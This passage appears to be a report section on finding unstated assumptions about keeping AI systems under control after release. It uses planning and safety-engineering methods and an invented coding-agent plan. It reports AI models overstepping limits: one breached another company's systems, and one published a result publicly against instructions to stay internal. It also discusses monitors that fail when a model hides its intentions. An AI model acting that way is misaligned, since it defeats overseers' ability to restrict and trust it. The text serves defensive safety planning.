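# Finding optimistic assumptions about control of an AI system before it is released

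## What does a release plan assume when it says that an AI system will stay under control?

A release plan sets out who can use a new AI system, what safeguards will be in place, and what the developer will do if something goes wrong. Release means making the system available for real use by the developer's own staff, selected customers, the public, or anyone who downloads the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a computer needs to run it).

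A release plan that says an AI system will stay under control claims that the system will go on behaving as it did in testing, that someone will notice if it does not, and that the developer will still be able to fix it or switch it off. Together these claims amount to control after release, which is the ability to see what a system in use is doing and to correct, restrict or withdraw it before it does serious harm. Because the tests are done before release, their results cannot establish these claims alone. The plan also has to assume something about the future, and often nobody has written that assumption down. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, which describes a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) thought that few organisations set out all their important assumptions.

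### What the developer still controls

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI models, from fully closed to fully open. Four forms of release cover most of the cases that matter for control.

Internal use is the easiest kind of deployment to overlook. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines deployment as applying a system to real-world tasks, which can include the developer's own work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) likewise separates research, where models run in sealed-off computing environments, from internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work. The developer owns the machines and knows every user, but its staff can give a model access to things that few outside customers could. In OpenAI's case, the Chinese news site IT之家 lists Slack messages, code repositories and internal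 infrastructure in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026).

When a developer releases a system to selected customers, it usually keeps the system on its own servers and adds a contract. If it offers public access through those servers, it has the same technical controls but far more users. Researchers call access through the developer's servers structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes its purpose as letting the developer enforce its rules of use, monitor, and revoke access through a controlled interface. Downloadable weights remove that interface. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls a download non-gated when anyone is free to take the available components. If the download is gated, the developer can restrict access only at the moment of download.

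How much control remains under each form of release depends on which part of control is meant. Observing means seeing what the system is doing soon enough, and in enough detail, to recognise trouble. Correcting means changing the model or its safeguards so that the fault stops. Restricting means narrowing who may use the system, with which tools, or for what. Withdrawing means ending its use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company did all four. During limited internal use of a model that can work alone for very long periods, the company observed unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, trained the model further, added a new monitor, and then restored access on a limited basis.

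| Form of release | Observe | Correct | Restrict | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Logs on the developer's own machines | One change reaches all staff | By person, project or tool | Access ends; effects outside the company remain |
| Selected customers, on the developer's servers | Logs, within what the contract allows | One change reaches all customers | By customer or feature | Access ends; so does any customer's work that relies on it |
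| Public access through the developer's servers | Mostly automated monitors, since staff cannot read everything | One change reaches all users | By account or feature, though people can open new accounts | Access ends; users keep the outputs they have |
| Downloadable weights | Little beyond public reports | A new version, which holders of the old one may ignore | Licence terms, or a gate at download | The official copy disappears; other copies do not |

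The table shows what a developer could do, but the developer may be doing less. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it monitors its frontier models across "most" internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. The form of release also doesn't determine who will use the model. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that a convenient interface can bring both open- and closed-weight models within reach of malicious people with little computer skill. A developer could add such an interface without changing the form of release, and then find that its monitoring team is too small for the larger number of users.

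### What counts as an assumption

For Dewar and colleagues, an assumption is any statement about the future that an organisation's plans or operations depend on. They deliberately count such a statement as an assumption whether or not it is true, and whether or not people regard it as a fact.

A release plan's requirements differ from its assumptions. A requirement states what must be true but gives no reason to believe that it is. For example, Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. (OpenAI, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), still treats such arguments as something to aim at.) The imagined system is open to anyone with a free account, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The sketch requires the chance of the system causing an event with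 1,000 or more deaths to stay below one in ten million a year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets another requirement, that a model with "High" capability stay undeployed until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

A risk estimate would be the developer's own figure for the chance of those deaths. That figure may hold only under the assumption that the member of staff reads the flags and acts on them. A forecast is a prediction, such as how much the model will improve in a year through better prompting, and it becomes an assumption once the plan relies on it.

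A precise risk estimate can rest on assumptions that nobody has examined. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) describes how Boeing estimated that a certain battery failure on its 787 would happen once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times as often as estimated. Leveson notes that such calculations often leave out operator error, flawed decisions and sometimes software, because nobody can quantify them reliably.

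Most assumptions need no attention, so planners need a way to find the ones that do. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan. For example, Army planners assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces, but Dewar and colleagues found that the plan would still work if it fought alone. The planners also assumed that their long-range weapons would be effective. This assumption was load-bearing, because the plan would be in serious trouble if the weapons were ineffective.

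An assumption is vulnerable if it could plausibly fail during the period that the plan covers. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives the example of a dinner invitation. The assumption that the guest will be free is shaky for a first date and fairly solid for a spouse's birthday. The length of the period matters because every assumption is vulnerable over an unlimited time. This is a problem for downloadable weights, because copies may still be running in ten years even if the developer's plan covers only two.

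An assumption is optimistic if the safety argument depends on it, it could plausibly fail, it favours release, and the developer has neither tested it nor planned for its failure. The earlier assumption that a member of staff will read the flags is optimistic if the safety argument needs that person, a surge of users could overwhelm them, and the developer has neither timed their responses nor arranged for a backlog. If the developer ran a drill or set up a reserve team, the assumption would no longer count as optimistic, though it would still be uncertain.

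### Five assumptions to look for

Two patterns are worth checking for first, because they make the others hard to see. In one, the plan assumes that present conditions will last. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans, in late 2000, appeared to count on an endless boom. The head of planning seemed surprised to hear this, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. For an AI system, these conditions include what the model can do once users connect it to new tools, how many users there are and what they want, how skilled attackers are, and how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning.

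Some AI models have improved faster than the plans for controlling them allowed for. In September 2026, OpenAI attributed a series of safety incidents to insufficient security controls and to models advancing faster than it had expected, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, which relays the company's remarks to Axios. A month earlier, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Much of the framework dated from 2023, and the company's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. The rewrite is also evidence that someone was checking whether the framework still fit. A plan can do better by stating when it expires. The sketch by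 Buhl and colleagues allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, plus a set amount of further training, and calls for a new safety case once the system exceeds those allowances.

The other pattern is a contingency phase without content. This phase should say what happens if control weakens or fails. A plan might promise "appropriate action" if monitoring reveals serious misuse, without saying who decides, on what evidence, how fast, whether the action is a warning or a shutdown, or what happens to customers who depend on the system. When a plan did not say what to do if the weapons proved ineffective, Dewar and colleagues took the omission as evidence that its makers had assumed the weapons would work. A contingency phase without content is harder to catch than a missing one, because a reader checking off the parts of the plan will find it there.

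Published policies often contain commitments to stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development as one of those elements. These conditions define when to stop, but much of the contingency phase still has to be written. In OpenAI's internal case, the company could pause at once, but it designed the new tests and monitor during the pause. That worked with a small group of employees, but it would be much harder with millions of users waiting for the service to come back.

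The two patterns reinforce each other. If a plan assumes that conditions will never change, nobody expects the contingency phase to begin, so nobody has a reason to fill it in. When someone does ask what would happen if they did, the answer tends to rest on three further beliefs.

One assumption is that safeguards fail independently. If two safeguards each miss one attack in a hundred and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same attack about once in ten thousand. If a single cause defeats both, the rate is still one in a hundred. Leveson gives the example of the blowout preventer on the Macondo oil well, the site of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, whose redundant units shared a common way of failing. OpenAI also relies on layers of safeguards, and expects that if one fails, others will help to prevent or limit harm. It also says that a monitor works less reliably when a model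 leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning. A flaw in training that made a model both misbehave and omit its intentions from that reasoning would therefore weaken two layers at once.

A release plan also assumes that people will intervene. The monitor that OpenAI added after its internal pause can stop a session and alert the user, who may then let the model carry on if the alarm looks false. That is a sensible way to handle false alarms, but it leaves the decision with someone who wants the task finished. Leveson's list of accident causes includes controls that were not in use although designers expected them to be, and operators who take shortcuts or turn off safety devices to work more efficiently. People also have to intervene within the response window, the time between the start of a failure and the point at which serious harm can no longer be prevented. IT之家 reports that OpenAI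 can cut off further output from its research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order, but someone has to give that order first.

The last assumption is that a release can be undone. OpenAI's *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) warned that it is difficult to stop a model's capabilities from spreading. Downloadable weights are the clearest case, but a similar problem has arisen in internal use, the form of release over which a developer has the most control. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI's long-running model published a result on a public code site, although its instructions confined it to an internal channel. The company quickly closed the posting, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cite it. The method was a better way of training a small model and was harmless, but pausing the model could not retract what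 it had already published.

### Why planners miss them

Assumptions probably go unnoticed most often because they are familiar. Dewar observes that a successful organisation forgets the assumptions that made its plan work. They become part of standard procedures and habits, and can become impossible to challenge because everyone accepts them. A developer that has released several models without serious trouble runs this risk, because each uneventful release makes the assumptions behind it look more like facts.

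Confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports one's view than to evidence against it, affects how a team judges whatever evidence remains. Leveson links it to overconfidence in forecasts and to denial of uncertainty and vulnerability. A team that wants to release a system will more easily remember the tests it passed than the ones it failed.

People may also take an event to be impossible or highly unlikely because they can't think of a cause for it, Leveson writes. Dewar opens his book with a vignette of US officers in 1940 who dismiss out of hand the suggestion that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii. Something similar may have happened with the long-running model. OpenAI says that earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a barrier, so its planners had no experience of one that kept trying. Leveson's remedy is to ask whether an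 assumption could fail in a given way during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is. Someone still has to think of the way in which it might fail.

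## How can a reviewer find the assumptions that a plan leaves unstated?

A reviewer who only asks what could go wrong with a release plan will tend to find the same problems as the people who wrote it. Military planners, safety engineers and psychologists have developed more specific procedures, and a short invented plan can show how they work.

Suppose that a company wants to release a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software by itself once someone has given it a task. The agent runs on the company's own servers, but it can change its customers' code and live systems. The plan has six lines:

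1. We will release the agent to 200 business customers for twelve months.
2. Customers will keep human approval on.
3. The agent will save each customer about a day of engineering work a week.
4. A second model will read the agent's logs and flag suspicious sessions.
5. An engineer on duty will review every flag within an hour.
6. If there is a serious problem, the team will respond as appropriate.

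The human approval setting makes the agent wait for a member of the customer's staff to approve a command that changes a live system before running it. The plan looks careful at first because it limits the number of customers and has both human and automatic checks.

### Starting from the words of the plan

RAND's assumption-based planning has five steps. Planners list the assumptions behind an existing plan and pick out those that are load-bearing and vulnerable. For each one, they choose signposts (events or thresholds that show the assumption is weakening), shaping actions to keep it true, and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

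Dewar and colleagues tried the method on a draft concept of how the Army would fight up to 15 years later. They read the documents, interviewed the writers, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions. The documents stated 15 of these and left out eight. Looking back at the nine assumptions they had published as examples, Dewar and colleagues thought that only the unstated ones would arguably have forced a significant change in the plan.

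Very few plans contain explicit reasoning of the form "the world will be like this, therefore we will do that", so the reviewer has to reconstruct it. Dewar and colleagues suggest taking each action the organisation intends and asking what would have to be true of the world for it to be the right choice. This works better for real choices than for promises of quality. An army that stresses offensive operations has turned down an alternative, presumably for a reason. Promising the highest-quality soldiers involves no such choice, because no army would aim for low-quality ones. Dewar's 2002 book describes a version of this technique called rationalising a plan, in which the planner separates the plan into actions and assumptions about the future, and then connects the two.

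The first line of the coding agent's plan gives an action but no assumption, so a reviewer can ask why it specifies 200 customers rather than 50 or 2,000. Suppose the authors explain that they based the number on a one-month pilot, in which 20 customers produced four flags a day, so they expect 40 a day from 200 customers. Each flag takes about 20 minutes to review, so with one engineer on duty at all hours the company can review 72 a day. The choice of 200 therefore depends on the unstated assumption that each customer will keep producing flags at about the pilot's rate. If that rate rises by more than 80%, the backlog will grow every day. The company will break its one-hour promise well before the rate rises that far, because flags don't arrive evenly spaced.

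Planners may deny that they made an assumption their plan leaves unstated. Dewar and colleagues therefore show that the assumption was made by using the weight of evidence, including earlier studies, speeches, and what people say in meetings. They also distinguish assumptions that planners have failed to notice from those that planners have suppressed. The Army's planners, for example, left out the assumption that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years. A software company might suppress the assumption that it will keep to the announced release date whatever the last tests show. Dewar and colleagues take no position on whether suppressed assumptions should become public, but they recommend reviewing them now and then, in private if necessary.

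Once the planners have listed their assumptions, outsiders can help find missing ones. Dewar advises showing them the list and saying "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which invites them to add something that seems obvious. He also warns that planning creates new assumptions. A manufacturer that responds to a competitor by rebuilding its factory in a novel way may come to depend on equipment arriving on time and interest rates staying stable, although neither mattered before. In the invented plan, the company added a second model because nobody could read all the logs, and it now depends on that model understanding what the agent is doing.

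Dewar and colleagues found that their method works better on mature plans, because a plan written without firm resource limits doesn't show which trade-offs the planners made. A reviewer who saw the coding agent's plan before anyone had settled the duty rota could not have worked out the limit of 72 flags.

### Negating each line

Next, the reviewer states the opposite of each assumption, asks whether the plan would have to change significantly if that were true, and looks for a plausible cause that could make it true during the twelve months.

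If the agent doesn't save customers a day a week, sales may suffer, but the arrangements for controlling it can stay as they are, so the reviewer can set that line aside. If customers turn off human approval, nobody checks for faulty commands before they reach a live system, and the plan needs another safeguard. This could plausibly happen, since the agent might ask for approval 60 times a day until an administrator switches the setting off to save time.

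The second model might stop detecting suspicious sessions if an update shortens the agent's logs, and the engineer might miss the one-hour limit if several flags arrive together. Either failure would leave the company without the warning that the rest of its plan relies on.

The last line is harder to negate because "The team will respond inappropriately" doesn't describe anything specific to look for. When a reviewer can't turn a line into an observable failure, the plan's authors need to replace it with something more concrete. Marshall observes in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* that every planned decision assumes the conditions for making it will be met. For the coding agent, one such condition is that somebody with the authority to suspend a customer can be reached at any hour. The reviewer can negate this by describing a three o'clock on a Sunday morning when the engineer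 on duty lacks that authority and the manager's phone is off. Scenario exercises can show what else the line leaves out.

The reviewer may still fail to think of the change that will matter. Dewar and colleagues addressed this problem for the Army by surveying 16 RAND staff and Army officers, 14 of whom completed all three rounds. They asked participants to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and knew only that there had been no major nuclear war. Each participant could ask ten yes-or-no questions before guessing what the Army's role had become. After the first round, participants saw each other's questions and could revise their own. The questions showed which changes participants thought would affect the Army, without requiring them to predict any.

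A reviewer could ask colleagues to imagine that they have been away since the coding agent's release and must decide whether it is still safe to run. The colleagues might ask whether any customer has turned approval off, or whether customers have connected the agent to tools it didn't have at release, a possibility that none of the six lines mentions. Outsiders may be better at this than the company's own staff. Dewar and colleagues thought that finding assumptions takes detailed knowledge of the organisation, but that outsiders are almost preferable for imagining how the world could change.

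The table gives the results for the invented plan, with a possible signpost and two kinds of action for each assumption that needs them.

| Assumption | Plausible cause of failure | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each customer produces flags at the pilot's rate | Customers start running the agent overnight | More than 55 flags a day for three days | Limit how many sessions a customer can run at once | Name four reserve reviewers and write their training material |
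| Customers keep human approval on | Frequent requests slow their staff down | Any customer turns the setting off | Group related requests so that staff see fewer | Build a restricted mode that cannot change live systems |
| The agent saves a day of work a week | Not load-bearing for control | None | None | None |
| The second model flags suspicious sessions | An update shortens the agent's logs | The model misses a planted test session | Retest the model before each update of the agent | Keep full command records that staff can search by hand |
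| The engineer reviews each flag within an hour | Several flags arrive together | Any flag waits 45 minutes | Put a second engineer on call | Set sessions to pause automatically after an hour |
| Someone with authority can be reached at any hour | The manager is asleep or travelling | A manager misses a weekly test call | Share the duty among three managers | Authorise the engineer in advance to suspend a customer |

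A hedging action covers only what the company must do in advance, such as naming reserve reviewers. Calling them in is a response to the signpost. According to Dewar and colleagues, an action can wait if a warning will leave enough time to complete it or, when there will be no warning, if the organisation can act quickly enough after the assumption has failed. For example, the company might learn at once that a customer has turned approval off, but it would need two months to build the restricted mode, so it has to build that mode before release. Training the reserve reviewers takes a week and the number of flags will probably rise gradually, so the training can wait for the signpost.

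### Why the question is whether it could fail

Neither RAND's method nor Leveson's adaptation of it to safety engineering starts with an estimate of how likely an assumption is to fail, even though likelihood is usually half of the definition of risk. Leveson's reason is that such estimates are often badly wrong for new systems, as Boeing's was for the 787's batteries.

A false assumption behind the estimated failure rate is a much more plausible explanation for the two battery failures than bad luck. At the estimated rate of one failure per 10 million flight hours, the expected number in the first 52,000 hours was 0.0052. If failures occur independently, the chance of at least two is roughly 0.0052² ÷ 2, or about one in 74,000. A reviewer who saw only the estimate could not have told which assumption was false.

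The pilot of the coding agent could mislead the company in a similar way. If none of the 20 pilot customers turned human approval off, the company might conclude that customers don't do this. Even if the 200 customers are just like the first 20, a count of zero out of 20 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of almost 14%, or about 28 of the 200 customers. The pilot also lasted one month and the release will last twelve, so customers will have far longer to get tired of the approval requests.

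Leveson also objects that engineers often give each hazard a likelihood early in the design, before anyone has studied how it might come about, and then drop the hazards with low scores. Nobody then looks for the causes that might have shown a score to be wrong. She says she has helped investigate many accidents caused by hazards that engineers had dismissed this way. In her method, engineers work out a hazard's causes before they judge it.

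Dewar and colleagues give the example of the U.S. Army's Cold War assumption that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed if an enemy had overrun Europe, the Europeans had asked the Army to leave, American public opinion had forced a withdrawal, or the Soviet threat had disappeared. The last of these happened, though planners wouldn't have picked it as the most plausible. They might have crossed it off if they had kept only the most likely causes.

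Almost anything could fail, so asking only whether failure is possible may produce an unmanageable list. Leveson accepts that plausibility is partly a stand-in for likelihood. She would not, for example, plan for a meteorite hitting an aircraft, because it has never happened and nothing has changed to make it more plausible. Dewar and colleagues let planners shorten a very long list by multiplying each assumption's importance by its probability of failing, but only if the organisation's leaders agree.

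Asking whether an assumption could fail is a good way to decide what to examine, but it doesn't determine how many resources each assumption should get. A company with ten vulnerable assumptions and enough staff to deal with four still has to rank them. Leveson would rank them by how severe the resulting harm could be, which is usually easier to judge than how likely it is. She also points out that an assumption can be worth checking occasionally even if it doesn't justify an expensive safeguard.

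### Starting from who controls what

Reading a plan line by line finds only assumptions connected to a particular line. Leveson's hazard analysis method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), starts instead from a diagram of who controls what. It is based on the idea that a system can cause an accident even when every part works as designed, if the people and devices controlling it fail to keep it within safe limits.

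The analyst begins with the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the coding agent, one loss is the destruction of a customer's data, and the hazard is that the agent runs a destructive command on a live system. The analyst then draws a diagram of everyone and everything that can influence whether this happens, with arrows for the actions they can take and the information they get back. A table can show the same information.

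| Who or what is in control | Action available | Information received |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's administrator | Turn human approval on or off | Complaints from staff |
| The customer's engineer | Approve or reject a command | The agent's description of the command |
| The second model | Flag a session | The agent's logs |
| The company's engineer on duty | Pause a session | Flags from the second model |
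| The company's manager | Suspend a customer | Calls from the engineer on duty |

Before the main analysis starts, a reviewer can already see that nobody at the company finds out when an administrator turns approval off. The earlier table listed that event as a signpost, but the company can't use it until it builds a way to see the setting. Leveson stresses that everyone who controls a system acts on a mental picture of its current state, and that accidents often follow when that picture no longer matches the system. At the Texas City refinery, operators believed that the liquid in a processing unit was below its limit, and the tank had no sensors above the maximum fill level that could have shown they were wrong.

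The analyst next takes each action in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. The person or device may fail to take a necessary action, take one that is itself unsafe, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it for too long. For the action of pausing a session, this produces the following:

- The engineer doesn't pause the session, because the flag looks like another false alarm.
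- The engineer pauses the agent halfway through moving a database and leaves the data in pieces.
- The pause comes after the agent has already run the destructive command.
- The engineer lifts the pause before anyone has found the cause.

The analyst asks how each of these could come about, and the answers reveal what the company has been assuming. The interrupted database is the most interesting case because it shows that the company had assumed that pausing the agent was harmless. Nothing in the six lines would have led a reviewer to that assumption. The company could shape the assumption by making the agent stop only at points where the data is intact, and hedge against its failure by taking a backup before each large change.

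STPA also covers cases where several people control the same thing. Leveson warns that each may assume that another is checking, so nobody does. The customer's engineer may approve commands without much thought because the company monitors the agent, while the company's engineer may dismiss flags because the customer has already approved the command. Each safeguard then weakens the other, even though the plan describes them as two layers of protection.

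Leveson's main worked example is TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them whether to climb or descend. The designers required it to work for two aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots, because they assumed that no commercial aircraft would fly faster than 600 knots. They also assumed that traffic density would not exceed 24 aircraft within five nautical miles over the next 20 years. Someone can later check whether assumptions this specific still hold. "Customers will keep human approval on" could be equally specific if the plan's writers added how many customers, for which commands, and until when.

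A safeguard can introduce new assumptions. The designers of TCAS realised that its instructions could distract pilots during take-off and landing, so they let pilots switch the instructions off. They then had to assume that pilots would use the switch only during take-off or on the final approach to parallel runways. If the coding agent's developer lets customers skip approval for routine commands, it will have to make a similar assumption about what customers count as routine.

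In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after several assumptions about TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, had failed. Pilots were supposed to follow TCAS if it contradicted the air traffic controller, but this rule was safe only if airlines trained them to obey it. The ground centre was also supposed to have two controllers on duty. Leveson reports that the centre had not met this staffing level at night for a while, and that the airline involved had not given the expected training for a long time. Apparently, either nobody had the job of checking the training or nobody was doing that job. A reviewer of the coding agent's plan might therefore ask, for each line about customers, whose job it is to check whether it is still true.

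### Two quicker procedures

A full STPA takes trained people and some time. Intelligence analysts use a simpler procedure called the key assumptions check. They write down their conclusion, list everything that must be true for it to hold, and ask why they believe each item and under what conditions it would be false. They keep only the assumptions the conclusion needs and note what would show that one had failed.

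In the invented case, the conclusion that the agent is safe enough to release to 200 customers requires, among other things, that they keep human approval on. PMI's *TAFT (this ain't freakin' Texas)*, a paper for project managers, sorts such beliefs into what a team has confirmed, what it could confirm but hasn't, and what it cannot know. The company has confirmed that 20 pilot customers kept approval on for a month. It could ask the other 180, before they sign, whether they intend to do the same. It cannot know whether they will still be patient with the approval requests in month nine, so it needs a signpost and a hedging action for that belief.

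The check is limited by the beliefs of the people doing it. Five engineers who all expect customers to read each command before approving it won't list that expectation as an assumption. Shaping Tomorrow's *Assumptions*, a guide for analysts, lists the influence of the team's own beliefs as a disadvantage of the method, along with the risk that the team doesn't know enough about the subject.

In a premortem, a technique developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, the person running it tries to get around this by telling people that the plan has already failed. The technique also helps people voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. McDermott (2023) describes a class that Klein taught at a conference. Klein gave the participants time to read the workshop's agenda and asked for questions or comments about the plan. Nobody spoke, which turned out to be part of the lesson. McDermott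 had noticed some oddities in the order of events but had explained them away.

In a premortem, the leader describes the failure as a fact, and each person, working alone, writes down reasons for it. The Uncertainty Project recommends that everyone then read their reasons aloud while someone records them, with no objections or discussion yet. Afterwards the group clarifies the reasons, puts similar ones together, and decides which call for a test or a change to the plan. The group may also estimate probabilities.

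For the coding agent, the leader might say that nine months have passed and the agent has wiped a customer's order database. One participant might write that human approval was on, but the customer's engineer clicked "approve" without reading. Negating that reason gives an unstated assumption, that people read what they approve. The company could watch the approval setting all year and see nothing wrong. A better signpost would be approvals that arrive faster than anyone could have read the command.

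In a series of studies reported in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), premortems reduced overconfidence but made people more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less likely to blame their own skill or effort. A developer's staff might similarly list mostly clever attackers and careless customers. For each outside cause, the person leading the premortem could ask which of the company's own decisions had left it exposed. For example, careless customers matter much less if the agent cannot delete a database.

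### How good the evidence is

Writers on the premortem often repeat that it improves people's ability to foresee problems by 30%. The number comes from an experiment that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989. Collins, in *The premortem*, quotes Klein's version, which is that imagining an event as already past increases the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. Collins reports that people in the experiment produced about 30% more reasons, but that the researchers did not assess how good those reasons were, so the result does not support the word "correctly". Someone who lists 13 causes of failure instead of 10 may or may not have found three more that matter.

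Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010. According to Collins, they had 178 university students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic, under five conditions. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. That effect is useful for an overconfident team. But the drop in confidence doesn't show that the students found the plan's real weaknesses, since people can also lose confidence in a good plan.

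The students then proposed solutions, after which confidence rose most in the premortem group. This may be reasonable if the solutions were good. But in a release review, a team could also be reassured by fixes that nobody has built yet. The engineers who have just decided to build a restricted mode for the coding agent shouldn't feel much safer until someone has built and tried it.

In *Improving Planning*, Peabody (2017) had teams drawn from 52 army cadets complete six timed field exercises, using a premortem for half of them and a standard military method of evaluating plans for the other half. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they needed no more time to plan or carry out the task. This is probably the best evidence for the technique, because it concerns what people did and not only how many reasons they wrote down.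 However, the exercises were short and the cadets saw at once when something had gone wrong, whereas the developer of a coding agent may not see the consequences of a bad assumption for months.

Peabody's other experiment was less favourable to the premortem. In it, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, either with a premortem or by imagining the worst case. The number of reasons and solutions did not differ significantly between the methods. A study of that size could have missed a modest difference, so it doesn't show that the methods are equally good. But it suggests that a reviewer who already asks people for the worst case shouldn't expect a premortem to produce a much longer list.

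Some evidence for STPA comes from industry. Leveson describes a trial at a drinking-water plant by Dokas and colleagues, who extended STPA to identify warning signs. They found 43 signs, only six of which the plant was already using. Managers and staff thought 14 were important enough to add to the plant's safety system. The trial shows that the extended analysis can find warning signs that experienced operators had not been watching for. But it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether another careful method would have found the same signs, and the managers' approval doesn't prove that the new signs prevent accidents. Leveson also documented the assumptions behind TCAS herself and found that the effort was reasonable, but she calls that experience anecdotal and asks for more careful evaluations.

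The evidence for assumption-based planning comes mainly from its developers. Dewar reports that a typical application uncovers at least one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, often to the planners' amazement. He admits that it is hard to count the surprises the method has prevented. Dewar and colleagues had earlier proposed a more modest test based on whether planners find the method useful. Techniques of this general kind have done well by that standard. NATO's *AltA Handbook* (2023), for instance, offers staff at every level of the alliance techniques for challenging plans. But planners may find a method useful for reasons other than the assumptions it uncovers, such as livelier meetings or plans that are easier to defend.

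None of these studies used a plan for releasing an AI system, so they don't show whether STPA would find more of a developer's unstated assumptions than a premortem would, whether either would do better than an experienced reviewer with no method, or whether the assumptions found would be the ones that later fail. Dewar and colleagues pointed out that following a single plan over time can't settle such questions unless there is a competing plan to compare it with. AI developers could come close to such a comparison with little effort. Before a release, two groups of reviewers could use different methods to list the unstated assumptions in the same plan, then put their lists away. A year later, the developer could compare both lists with what had gone wrong.

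## How can the written safety argument be tested?

A safety case sets out how a developer's beliefs about a release lead to the conclusion that it is safe, which a list of assumptions does not show. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the method formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

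A safety case contains claims, evidence, inferences and a stated context, and there can be hidden assumptions in all four. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the engineer on duty reviews every flag within an hour". The evidence might be a test result or a log. An inference connects the evidence to a claim, or several smaller claims to a larger one. The context specifies which system, users and period the argument covers, and what counts as harm.

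### An argument about withdrawing the agent in time

Suppose that the company releasing the coding agent wants to show that it can withdraw the agent from a customer before the agent destroys that customer's data. The argument covers the tested version of the agent, the 200 customers and the twelve months of the release:

1. The second model flags a harmful session within 5 minutes of its start, because it did so for all 50 harmful sessions that the company planted in a test.
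2. The engineer on duty decides what to do within 60 minutes of a flag, because no decision in the pilot took longer than 40.
3. The agent stops within 5 minutes of that decision, because it stopped within two in a drill.
4. A harmful session needs at least 120 minutes to destroy data beyond recovery, because customers' systems replace their backups only every two hours.
5. Detection, decision and withdrawal take at most 70 minutes together, so the company will withdraw the agent with at least 50 minutes to spare.

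The 120 minutes are the response window. The addition is correct, but the argument depends on several unstated assumptions.

The claim in line 3 depends on what "stops" means. If it means only that the agent issues no new commands, a deletion the agent has already scheduled on the customer's system will still run. The inference in line 5 assumes there are no other steps. If the engineer needs a manager's permission to suspend a customer, the spare 50 minutes may run out before the manager answers the phone.

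The evidence for line 1 is relevant only if the planted sessions resemble the harmful sessions that will occur. If the same team wrote both the planted sessions and the second model's instructions, the test may show only that the model catches what the team had already thought of. The context specifies the agent's version but not what customers connect it to. Customers who gave the agent control of their backups could cut the response window to a few minutes without any change to the agent.

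### Three ways to attack it

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in a safety case may be wrong. Reviewers can look for defeaters by going through the argument line by line and trying three kinds of attack.

They can refute the claim by finding a case in which it is false. Line 4 fails this way because if a session corrupts the data ten minutes before the next backup, that backup will replace the good copy with a bad one. If harmful sessions start at random times, a response that takes 70 minutes will come before the backup in only 50 cases out of 120, or about 42%.

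Reviewers can question the evidence. For example, the engineers may have filled in the decision times in the pilot from memory at the end of each shift, or someone may have adjusted the second model after seeing the planted sessions.

They can also accept the evidence but deny that it supports the claim. The second model caught all 50 planted sessions, but that result is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a model that misses almost 6% of such sessions. The pilot's decision times may be accurate, but they come from a month with four flags a day, and the company expects 40. Reviewers can easily overlook this kind of defeater because they will find nothing wrong with the results themselves.

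A reviewer can judge how strongly a result supports a claim by comparing how likely the result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. For example, a company able to stop its agent quickly might have a 95% chance of passing the drill in line 3, while a company unable to do so in a real emergency might still have a 60% chance, because the drill took place on a quiet Tuesday morning. If the company passes, a reviewer who began with even odds should then give the claim a probability of 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. If the drill were hard enough that the second company had only a 10% chance of passing, a pass would raise that probability to about 90%.

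### The review of Google DeepMind's argument

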